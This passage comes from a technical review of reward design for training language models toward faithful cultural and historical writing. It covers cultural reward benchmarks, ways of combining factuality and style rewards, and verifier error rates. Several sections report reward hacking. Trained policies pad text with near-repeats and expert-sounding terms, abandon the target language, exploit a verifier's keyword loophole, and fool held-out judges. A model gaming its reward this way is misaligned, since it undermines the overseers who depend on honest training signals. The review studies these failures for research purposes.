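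The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. NormCompass, the researchers' own set of 222 scenarios, and CultureForest both test open-ended answers, while CulShield tests cultural knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Training reward | NormCompass (1–5) | CultureForest | CulShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 56.2 | 73.1 |
| General preference model | 3.52 | 24.0 | 76.7 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 | 80.2 |
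| CRISP with norm classifier | 3.86 | 60.3 | 77.9 |

The general preference model also lowered CultureForest scores for the other two policies. Some of the drop may be due to formatting, since badly formatted answers can lower scores on that test. CRISP raised the CulShield score for all three policies, but the general preference model raised it slightly more for one, and adding the norm classifier reduced the gain for two. Multiple-choice questions also don't measure how often a policy invents customs when it writes freely.

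A separate test shows that a general preference model can be a poor judge of norms. For each scenario, Yuan and colleagues wrote an appropriate answer, a generic one, and a polite one that broke the norm, all similar in style and length. In a scenario about a German farewell gift, the general models preferred the advice to thank everyone warmly and open the gift later in private, while CRISP preferred the appropriate answer, which was to open it in front of the group. Across the test, CRISP more reliably distinguished appropriate answers from norm-breaking ones than the general models did.

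GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the training labels and the NormCompass scores, so part of the improvement on that test may reflect its own preferences. Two people also rated 100 responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, their agreement was 0.70 with each other and 0.73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Like GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw the target norm, so their ratings show that it applied the norms much as people did but don't test whether the norms described the cultures correctly.

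### Testing reward models on cultural substance

Before using a reward model for this kind of training, a developer would want to know whether it recognises good answers about different cultures. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, CARB, to test this. It has 8,576 sets of answers covering ten cultures, each represented by a language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. The questions concern everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language use such as idioms.

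Each set contains one good answer and three bad ones. To produce the good answers, the researchers gave leading language models relevant cultural reference material. For the bad ones, they gave models material that didn't match the question, then removed answers too similar to the correct material. As in RewardBench 2, a reward model passes if it ranks the good answer first.

Qwen3-235B, a language model used as a judge, performed best, passing 76.5% of the time. It did better in German (83.4%) than in Arabic (69.9%). The best reward model that outputs only a score passed 73.0% of the time. Values were the hardest subject and safety the easiest.

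Zhang and colleagues then checked whether CARB predicts training results. They used GRPO to train copies of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with 17 different reward models, and tested the resulting policies on three cultural benchmarks. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results (r² > 0.6). M-RewardBench, a translated general benchmark, accounted for less than 10%. CARB is therefore useful for choosing a reward model, but these results don't show which choice would reduce fabrication, because GPT-4o's ratings of open-ended answers combined faithfulness with cultural relevance and helpfulness.

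A high score could also come from superficial clues, so the researchers edited answers to see what changed a reward model's scores. One example is "In China, parents give out red eggs when a baby is a month old." Replacing the eggs with white candles changes the cultural substance, so a good reward model's score should change a lot. The score should change only a little when the sentence is translated, rephrased or stripped of "In China", because these edits preserve that substance.

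They made such changes to 100 examples from each of the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets and tested ten reward models. The three that ranked highest on CARB within their types (one score-only model and two generative judges) reacted most to cultural substance. The other seven reacted more to labels, language or wording. With one of those seven, a policy might raise its reward by naming the country more often or switching language, without getting the customs right. The evidence is less direct for the generative judges, because the researchers measured the probability a judge assigned to each answer's text rather than the judge's verdict.

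Their remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a judge to write explicit cultural criteria before it chooses between two answers. During GRPO training, the judge receives a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The reward is higher if the criteria make the correct choice more probable than it would be without them. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 62.6% to 78.8%.

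Much of that gain probably came from the training data. RM-R1, an existing method for training judges to reason, originally scored 54.6%, but it scored 75.5% after Zhang and colleagues retrained it on comparable data. Think-as-Locals itself therefore added about three points, and it also made the judge more sensitive to cultural substance and less sensitive to labels, language and wording. But the judge still generates its criteria from what it learned in training, so if its information about a custom is wrong, it may confidently apply a false criterion.

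### Whose account of a culture

All these scores depend on someone's description of a culture. The studies used different references and checked different parts of their work with people.

| Study | Reference | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Answers by a language model, based on existing cultural datasets | Four students proficient in Chinese and English compared answers to 100 questions |
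| Liu and colleagues | Material from the China Intangible Cultural Heritage website | The team reviewed 12,000 examples that a language model had expanded |
| Zhao and colleagues | Each country's most common survey answers | The team labelled 101 responses, using Chinese norms only |
| Yuan and colleagues | Norms from three existing datasets | Two annotators rated 100 responses |
| Zhang and colleagues | A cultural guide, survey questions, idiom collections and other datasets | Three annotators refined the prompts and checked 200 sets per culture |

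Annotators need to know the culture as well as its language. The four students in the CulFiT study agreed closely, but their languages qualified them to judge only some of the cultures in a worldwide test. In the CultureRL check, GPT-4o-mini's reward matched the human label for 81% of the responses, but its accuracy for the eight countries outside the check is unknown. The annotators for CARB agreed more than 80% of the time on which answers were appropriate and which were inaccurate.

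Even knowledgeable people may disagree about the reference answer. The heritage study dates Chinese shadow theatre to the Western Han dynasty, citing a story in the *Book of Han* about a man who used light to recreate Emperor Wu's Lady Li. It gives "Song Dynasty" as an example of a wrong answer. Yet some historians regard the Han story as legend and find the first firm evidence of shadow theatre in the Song dynasty, about a thousand years later. A reward based on the traditional account would therefore penalise an answer that follows these historians. A more careful reference could include both accounts and give credit to an answer that presents the Han origin as tradition and the Song evidence as documented history.

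The choice of group also matters because a single Arabic category covers many countries, and a national survey majority combines regions, classes and religions. Yuan and colleagues warn that their norms are references for particular contexts, not rules for every member of a group. A reward that checks only whether an answer matches the listed norm can't preserve that distinction unless the reference states where and to whom the norm applies.

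None of these five studies measures fabrication with and without the cultural part of the reward. The closest comparisons are the small rise in CulFiT's precision after DPO and the 11 additional correct answers in the heritage experiment. CulFiT's precision metric can count a true claim as a miss or a false one as a match, and the heritage test counts correct answers but not invented details.

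## Combining grounding and fluency in one reward

A policy rewarded only for claims that a verifier can confirm may write a history that is dull or very short. A composite reward can also encourage good prose, but how it combines the scores determines whether good prose can offset an invented fact.

### Weighted sums

The simplest composite multiplies one score by a weight and adds the other:

R = w · factual score + style score

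Under the earlier payoff rule with λ = 2, a detail with a 40% chance of being right, such as the school in the example biography, changes the factual score by −0.8 on average. If the detail also raises the style score by a, including it still increases the combined reward on average whenever a is greater than 0.8w, where w is the weight on the factual score. With w = 0.5, any style increase above 0.4 is enough.

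Any style bonus lowers the probability of being correct at which a detail breaks even. This threshold is (λ − a/w)/(1 + λ). With λ = 2, it is 67% with no bonus, 57% when a/w is 0.3 and 33% when a/w is 1. At a/w = 2 it reaches zero, so even a detail that is certainly false breaks even. Increasing w moves the threshold back toward 67%, but to choose w the designer has to know how large the style bonuses can get.

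Fine-Grained RLHF is an early experiment with a reward that sums separate scores. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark which parts of an answer were irrelevant, which were false or unverifiable, and what was missing. They trained a reward model on each kind of mark, then used PPO to train T5-large, a small language model, to answer questions from supplied passages. Each clause earned +1 or −1 for relevance, weighted 0.3, and each sentence earned +1 or −1 for factuality, weighted 0.5. The whole answer also received a completeness score, weighted 0.3.

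Because a program split clauses at commas and semicolons, punctuation could determine whether a false sentence raised or lowered the reward. The false sentence "The fire began in a Pudding Lane bakery in 1665" counts as one relevant clause, so it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The same claim written with a comma, "The fire began in 1665, in a Pudding Lane bakery", counts as two and scores 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, so including it raises the policy's reward (ignoring completeness and the drift penalty).

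The researchers also removed one reward at a time. The scores below come from the reward models themselves and are averages over three runs.

| Training | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
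| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

When Wu and colleagues trained without the factuality reward, the share of factual sentences fell well below that of the starting model. They report that the policy answered directly without drawing on the passages and produced many hallucinations. Its answers were also the shortest in the table, so fabrication can increase without answers getting longer.

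Raising the relevance weight alone from 0.2 to 0.3 and then 0.4 reduced the share of factual sentences on the test set from 86.0% to 81.6% and then 76.0%. This is probably because the relevance reward penalised background material, which the policy mostly took from the passages and so got right. Adjusting only the style part of a summed reward can therefore change how factual the policy's output is.

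### Normalising each score separately

GRPO's advantages depend only on differences within a group of answers. If style scores vary widely within the group and claim scores hardly vary, style has much more influence on the advantage, even when the two scores have equal weights. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when the scores are uncorrelated, each score's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. With standard deviations of 0.05 for claims and 0.2 for style, the correlations are 0.24 and 0.97.

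They saw the effect in English-to-Japanese translation. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, a learned score for agreement with a reference translation, and a readability score for Japanese. When they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability.

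To fix this, they apply the GRPO formula to each score separately and then add the resulting advantages. This raised BLEURT to 0.66 and readability to 0.69. In 68.8% of comparisons, GPT-4o-mini chose the new policy's translation over the starting model's, compared with 35.6% for the policy trained on the plain sum.

The table below shows how the two methods would treat four accounts of the Great Fire. The claim score is the share of supported claims, and the last column averages the two separate advantages.

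| Answer | Claim score | Style score | Advantage from the plain sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | −1.34 | −0.21 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.50 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.34 | +0.21 |

The plain sum reinforces D most, although a tenth of its claims are unsupported, and discourages A, which is entirely accurate. Separate normalisation improves on this by ranking B first, but D still has a positive advantage and A a negative one.

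Scores that directly oppose each other remain a problem. Suppose two plain answers are true and a third is elegant but false, so that the claim scores are 1, 1, 0 and the style scores are 0, 0, 1. Every sum is 1, so GRPO gets no training signal. Normalising the scores separately doesn't help, because the claim advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, the style advantages are the reverse, and the totals are all zero. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless gives this pattern as one where separate normalisation preserves the difference. Giving facts a larger weight than style would break the tie under either method.

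Separate normalisation also can't supply a check that the designer left out. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to write texts of thousands of words, using three rewards. A preference model scored the writing, and a format score penalised repetition and a wrong layout. The length score was 1 if the text fell within a target range. Below the range, it was the text's length divided by the lower limit, and above the range it also declined. The team normalised each score within its group and averaged the three advantages:

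A = (A_length + A_writing + A_format) / 3

This kept length and format from overwhelming the writing score. On the team's own set of 100 writing tasks, the finished model had an Elo rating of 1447, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 1343. The same starting model reached only 971 with supervised fine-tuning. But none of the three rewards checks claims against evidence, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their writing score does not cover detailed factuality. The judge's instructions for the 100 tasks list relevance, writing quality, creativity, specific detail and tone, so an invented detail could improve a model's rating.

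The length score could make the problem worse for historical text. Suppose a user asks for a 3,000-word life of an obscure abbot, with a target range of 2,700 to 3,300 words, and the model has learned enough facts to fill 540 words. An account limited to those facts scores 0.2 for length, while one that adds 2,200 words of invented material scores 1. The researchers did not look for this, but they found that the policy exploited the rewards in other ways. It opened texts with stock phrases such as "Early morning", repeated passages with slight changes to reach the target length, and inserted expert-sounding terms that raised the writing score.

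### Gates

A gate adds one part of the reward only if another part passes a test. For factual writing, the policy would receive its style score only when the verifier finds no errors.

Liu and colleagues compared gating a reward with reducing its weight on mathematics tasks. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying short is much easier than being correct, so the model learned to do that first and lost some accuracy. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly reduced the pressure to be short.

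They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On four other tests, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. If style, like length, is easier to improve than accuracy, rewarding style only when the facts are correct could help factual writing in the same way, though history usually lacks the definite check that mathematics has.

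*HARPO*, by researchers at Huawei, applies a gate to writing based on sources. A verifier reads the source and the answer and marks any unsupported passages. If it marks nothing, the answer earns

R = 1 + writing score

Otherwise, the reward is minus the fraction of the answer's text that is marked, regardless of the writing score. For example, an answer with 5% of its text marked gets −0.05. The writing score comes from comparing the answer with a reference answer on qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and novelty.

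The researchers compared this with a linear mix, which scales the writing score to between 0 and 1 and averages it with the same factual score. The table shows both rules applied to four answers, along with the GRPO advantages.

| Factual score | Writing score | Average | Gate | Advantage, average | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.34 | +0.59 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
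| −0.05 | 0.9 | 0.425 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.96 |
| −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.075 | −0.05 | −1.42 | −0.96 |

Both the average and the gate rank the faithful answers first. This holds for any writing scores between 0 and 1, because under the average a clean answer gets at least 0.5 and a marked one always gets less. But only the average rewards a fabricated answer for its style, so it barely discourages the well-written fabrication (−0.25), while the gate strongly discourages it (−0.96).

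The difference between the average and the gate matters most once an answer contains a marked passage. Suppose an extra detail raises the writing score by 0.1 and, if false, adds 5 percentage points to the marked share. In a clean answer with a writing score of 0.5, adding the detail raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true exceeds about 90% under the average and 94% under the gate. If the answer already has one marked passage, adding a detail that is certainly false still raises the reward by 0.025 under the average but lowers it by 0.05 under the gate.

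When every answer in a group has failed, the average reinforces the better-written ones, while the gate reinforces those with the smallest share of words marked as unsupported. The policy can reduce that share by inventing less or by adding more supported text around the same inventions. For example, ten invented words make up 5% of a 200-word answer but 2.5% of a 400-word one.

### HARPO's experiments

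The training prompts included 2,217 documents to summarise, 1,452 questions with supporting text and 3,000 creative-writing requests. The main comparison covers four rewards, each used to train Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The first two columns give the percentage of outputs in which a judge found a fabrication, for summaries of 831 documents and for answers to 2,556 questions that draw on several documents. The last two give scores on creative-writing prompts and on difficult general prompts.

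| Reward | Summaries | Multi-document answers | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Fabrication only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Linear mix | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| Gate and reordered data | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training on writing alone more than tripled the number of summaries with fabrications, from 61 of the 831 to 202. Training against fabrication alone reduced the number to 6 but lowered both writing scores by about half. The full HARPO recipe left 9 summaries with fabrications and scored well above the starting model on creative writing. The linear mix left 31, but it did slightly better than HARPO on creative writing and on the multi-document questions, where it led by three answers.

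Fabrication fell slightly on the multi-document questions under the writing-only reward. Those questions mostly call for a short, specific answer, which may leave less room for embellishment than a summary does. The effect of rewarding only the writing therefore depends on the task, and an open request for a historical account is probably closer to the summaries.

Answer length changed along with fabrication. On the summaries, the writing-only policy's answers got longer throughout training, while the fabrication-only policy's answers quickly became short. Under HARPO, length rose until about step 60 and then levelled off.

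HARPO differs from the linear mix in more than the gate, because it also controls the order of the training data. At step t of T, the share of creative-writing prompts is

r(t) = 0.9 · cos(πt/2T) + 0.05

This share starts at 95%, is about 69% halfway through and ends at 5%, so most tasks late in training are source-based. The researchers compared this schedule with a constant mixture and the reverse order.

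| Order of the training data | Summaries | Multi-document answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mixture | 4.09 | 1.17 | 23.65 |
| Source-based tasks first | 9.64 | 1.72 | 34.30 |
| Creative writing first | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 |

The order of the tasks had a very large effect. When source-based tasks came first, fabrication in summaries rose from 7.34% before training to 9.64% after, despite the gate. The gate probably did little in the last part of that run, because creative requests seldom come with a source to contradict.

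With a constant data mixture, the gated reward also did slightly worse than the linear mix on all three measures. The paper does not state which data schedule was used with the linear mix. If it was also constant, these results show no benefit from the gate, and the schedule explains HARPO's whole lead. If it was HARPO's schedule, the gate would account for the drop from 3.73% to 1.08%. A fair test would train with both rewards under both schedules.

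The researchers ran each experiment only once. A gap of 9 to 31 summaries is too large to be explained by the choice of test documents, but one run can't show how much results vary between training runs. The verifier that supplied the reward also judged the outputs, which could inflate the scores of policies trained with it. HARPO also improved on the starting models in four more Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, cutting fabrication in summaries by between 64% and 78% and raising the creative-writing score each time. The researchers didn't train a linear mix for these models.

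### The argument for a softer combination

Gating works less well when few answers pass. Suppose a historical account makes 20 claims and each has an independent 90% chance of passing. The whole account passes about 12% of the time, and about 35% of groups of eight accounts contain none that pass. In those groups, a strict gate gives no reward for writing well. HARPO's starting model already passed on about 93% of summaries, so its gate rarely withheld the reward.

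Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, argue for a soft sum instead. In their earlier work on long answers, an all-or-nothing claim score sharply reduced the number of claims. They now also reward coverage of a list of key points. For each question, two language models draft lists and a third merges them. If an answer misses any required points, its coverage score C is 0.8 times the share of required points it covers. If it covers them all, C is 0.8 plus up to 0.2 for optional points. Covering four of five required points gives 0.64, and covering all five plus two of five optional ones gives 0.88.

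The full reward is

R = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · J

where G is 1 if the verifier finds every factual sentence supported and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the starting model, under instructions not to focus on factuality. The team trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards and changed nothing else. The support, coverage and sentence figures are averages over four tests of long answers, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the policy's creative writing to a fixed competitor's.

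| Reward | Answers fully supported | Coverage score | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, number of supported sentences, preference | 30.8% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 0.48 | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 29.2% |
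| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding coverage alone more than halved the share of fully supported answers, even though the key points came from references where these were available. The policy covered more key points but wrote more than twice as many factual sentences, and the reward did not penalise unsupported ones. Rewarding support alone had the opposite effect. The three-part sum raised all of the starting model's figures. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, it again improved support, coverage and creative writing, although the number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 17.8. Rewarding support alone cut that number to 8.6 and lowered the coverage score from 0.36 to 0.16.

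The drawback of the soft sum is weaker pressure against fabrication. Nearly three quarters of the answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence, compared with 59% under the support-only reward. The formula helps explain this. A fully supported answer receives at least 0.5 and a failed one at most 0.5, but once one sentence has failed, G is 0 and further inventions don't lower the reward. If they help the answer win the preference comparison, they raise the reward by 0.1.

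Wang and colleagues also conclude that gating the coverage score would hurt performance on new tasks as much as rewarding support alone. Their main results include no run with such a gate, so they show only that a strict support score is harmful when nothing else rewards content. HARPO's gate rewards content whenever an answer passes, and HARPO's creative-writing score rose. The two findings are compatible, and a gate may work better for short texts with a source than for long accounts that rarely pass.

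Neither design has a good result for long accounts written from memory. In one of the four tests, the trained Qwen3-4B policies wrote biographies without any source, and fewer than 1% of their answers were fully supported, whichever reward was used in training. The standard is harsh, since a biography with 17 factual sentences, each 80% likely to be right, would meet it only about 2% of the time. The team attributes the result mainly to the information about these people stored in the model, which none of these rewards was designed to change.

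## What happens when the verifier is wrong

A grounded reward is only as reliable as its verifier, which can be wrong in two ways. If it misses a fabrication, the policy gets the same reward as for a fact and learns to write more such fabrications. It can also wrongly flag a true claim, which teaches the policy to leave out claims of that kind.

Suppose a model's account of the Great Fire of London mentions the baker's cat, which is made up, and the molten lead that ran from St Paul's, which the diarist John Evelyn recorded. If the verifier accepts the cat and marks the lead as false, training makes the model more likely to mention the cat in later answers and less likely to mention the lead.

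### How each error changes the payoff

The earlier payoff rule gave +1 for a true detail and −λ for a false one. In practice the trainer can't see which details are true, so the policy gets +1 for a detail that the verifier passes and −λ for one that it flags. Let s be the chance that the verifier flags a false detail and f the chance that it flags a true one. If s is larger than f, a detail with probability p of being true is worth including when

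p > (s − 1/(1 + λ)) / (s − f)

With λ = 2, this gives the following thresholds.

| False details flagged (s) | True details flagged (f) | Detail is worth including if its chance of being true exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 67% |
| 70% | 0% | 52% |
| 70% | 10% | 61% |
| 97% | 30% | 95% |
| 30% | 0% | no minimum |

The verifier in the last row misses so many fabrications that including even a detail that is certainly false raises the expected reward. The verifier above it catches nearly every fabrication, but the policy maximizes its expected reward by leaving out details that it would get right nine times in ten. In historical writing, this incentive adds to the pressure to omit or soften facts.

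On average, a true detail earns (1 + λ)(s − f) more than a false one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, call the difference s − f J. If the errors are random, theory predicts that training moves in the right direction at a speed proportional to J, makes no progress when J is zero and goes the wrong way when J is negative. (They use "false positive" for a wrong answer that earns a reward. In tests of fabrication detectors, the same term means a false alarm.)

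### Errors that the policy can repeat

Verifier errors are rarely random, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that their rate matters less than whether the model being trained can find and repeat them. In one study they review, reversing the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. This did not happen when the word worked only half the time.

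False alarms can shape behaviour too. One policy began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

In historical text, the trigger might be a kind of detail instead of a word. A verifier could catch every wrong coronation date but no invented cats, and still score well on average. Because s is zero for the cats, the policy can learn that invented household details go unpenalized. This is an extrapolation, because most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

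### Testing verifiers on human labels

To measure these errors, researchers compare a verifier's verdicts with people's. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 answers that six language models had written from supplied material. The models answered everyday questions, summarised news and described businesses from structured data. Two annotators marked the fabricated passages in each answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained any, and a third reviewer examined large disagreements.

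A verifier's recall is the share of fabricated answers that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged answers that are fabricated. (This differs from the precision of an answer, which is the share of its claims that are true.) *HARPO* reports recall and precision on the RAGTruth test set for its reward model and for larger general models. The last two columns convert these figures into errors per 100 fabricated answers.

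| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Fabrications missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HARPO*'s reward model | 85.9% | 71.6% | 28 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B, its starting model | about 69% | 80.7% | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 89.8% | 10 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 93.0% | 7 | 74 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 54.8% | 91.2% | 9 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.0% | 98.7% | 1 | 121 |

(For Qwen3-4B, the paper prints a precision of 60.9%, which doesn't fit its own F1 score. The figure above follows from the F1 score and the recall.)

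The larger models miss few fabrications but flag many clean answers. Under *HARPO*'s gate, a clean answer that is flagged loses its whole writing score, so using GPT-4o as the verifier would often penalise good, accurate prose. The specialised reward model rarely flags clean answers, but it marks 28 of every 100 fabricated answers as clean, and these can receive their full writing score.

Recall also varied by task. It was 77.2% on business descriptions but 60.8% on summaries, the task closest to writing history from a source, so the reward model would miss about 39 of every 100 fabricated summaries. The model located fabrications imprecisely too. On summaries, the passages it marked had an F1 score of 52.1% against those marked by humans. This imprecision affects the penalty, because its size depends on how much text the model marks.

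General models can be too lenient as well as too suspicious. On mathematics problems, they tend to accept wrong answers, while simple matching rules reject right ones, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). A trainer therefore has to measure a verifier's errors on the task at hand.

A verifier's precision also falls as the policy improves. Suppose a verifier flags 72% of fabricated answers and 6% of accurate ones. If 400 of 1,000 answers are fabricated, it flags 288 of them and 36 accurate ones, so 89% of its flags are right. If training reduces the fabricated answers to 50, it flags 36 of them and 57 accurate ones, so only 39% of its flags are right, and most of the penalties late in training would fall on accurate answers.

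### Errors in the human labels

Some of the answers counted as false alarms may contain fabrications that the original labels missed. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second reading of 408 RAGTruth examples that raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. After a recheck of the full test set, the paper reports 1.68 times as many fabrications as in the original labels. If that ratio holds for whole answers, 100 fabricated answers become 168. *HARPO*'s reward model flagged about 83 answers for every 100 that the original labels counted as fabricated, so its recall would be at most 50%.

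The new labels have problems too. A language model chose which cases to recheck, about 58% of the total, and the two people who reviewed them had developed a competing detector. But other work also suggests that the general models' flags are often justified. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to mark fabrications in new answers to RAGTruth prompts. The model's main error was flagging too much, but a clear majority of the passages it flagged were real fabrications.

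Careful human readers also make mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators checked sentences against long documents. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and labels that two annotators agreed on were 89% accurate.

### One model as reward and judge

*HARPO* acknowledges the need for caution because the reward model that trained the policy also counted the fabrications afterwards. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries contain fabrications that the verifier can catch and another 4 contain fabrications that it can't. If training reduces the catchable ones to 1 and raises the others to 13, the measured rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the true rate stays at 14%.

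*HARPO*'s reward model flagged only 9 of the trained policy's 831 summaries, but this is not an estimate of the true fabrication rate. If the summaries used to test the reward model contained fabrications as often as those in the whole RAGTruth collection (about 30%), it raised false alarms on about 6% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would flag about 50 of 831 summaries even if none contained a fabrication. The lower count may mean that it makes fewer false alarms on these documents, or that the policy learned to avoid whatever sets them off.

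A shared judge doesn't always exaggerate the improvement. In the summarisation experiments by Roit and colleagues, the stronger reward raised the share of summaries that the classifier judged to be supported by 31 points, and the share that human raters judged to be supported by 29. The classifier still accepted far more of the final summaries than the raters did.

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 use separate judges, with mixed results. The improvements in *Copying Is Not Grounding* held up when human annotators judged them, and those in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* held up when a different model did. But when Luo and colleagues re-ran two retrieval-based rewards, they found no clear gain on the smaller Qwen3 models.

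Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical answers in which a judge set the reward by applying a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge avoided this problem, but separate judges that weren't given the list still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

The medical study distinguishes errors made by the verifier from flaws in the standard it applies. A better judge can apply the criteria more accurately, but it can't make up for criteria that omit what makes an answer good.

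A second language model does not necessarily provide an independent check. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. In another study, policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge reserved for the final evaluation.

An independent check therefore needs people to read at least a sample of answers from before and after training, with the sources at hand and without knowing which answers are which. The sample must include answers that the verifier passed, because reading only flagged answers can reveal false alarms but not missed fabrications. If readers found nothing wrong in 300 randomly chosen passed answers, the true error rate among all passed answers would probably be below 1%. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring both kinds of error on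 the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, because a verifier's accuracy can change as the policy changes.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three small T5 models with PPO on the question-answering data from Fine-Grained RLHF. They varied the number of training steps for the reward models, which gave factuality reward models between 64% and 77% accurate. They found the same pattern for relevance and completeness.

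Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones gave more suitable rewards and kept training stable. Their explanation is inconsistent for factuality. They report that the best reward model's scores varied less than the most accurate model's, but then attribute its success to its scores varying more.

The measurement is also weak. The separate model that judged factuality was only 77.8% accurate, barely better than the best reward model under test. Some T5-small policies scored above 95% with this judge, but it makes too many errors to establish scores that high. Accuracy also treats accepting a false sentence and rejecting a true one as the same error. If 70% of sentences are true, a reward model that accepts everything is 70% accurate but catches no fabrications.

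Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a clearer reason why accuracy might not be enough. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, they prove that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, with a high-quality reward model standing in for the truth. A reward that kept that model's rankings but squeezed its scores together improved the policy more slowly than learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's answers correctly.

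The advantage of the less accurate rewards was temporary. With longer training, true quality stopped rising sooner under these rewards than under more accurate ones, and it could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Neither the rewards nor the tests measured factuality, so the result explains how such a paradox could arise but doesn't confirm the one Chen and colleagues reported.

If a verifier shrinks all the score differences by the same factor, GRPO would cancel the effect because it divides by the scores' standard deviation. But it has nothing to learn from when a strict verifier gives every answer in a group the same score. An all-or-nothing check of long biographies may be perfectly accurate and still provide no training signal if every biography contains an error, while a rougher count of errors would at least give the better answers higher scores.

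A verifier's accuracy still matters. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges at least 92% accurate improved it. These results support trying several verifiers in short training runs, but not deliberately choosing a poor fact checker.

### Thin and disputed evidence

A verifier that reads its evidence perfectly can still fail if the evidence is missing. RAGTruth counts any claim that the supplied text doesn't mention as fabricated, even one that may be true, such as the real name of a local officer. Niu and colleagues gave these passages an extra label so that users could treat them differently. Counting unmentioned claims as fabricated makes sense when the task is to report what a document says, but no single document should be expected to cover everything in the history of a little-known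 place.

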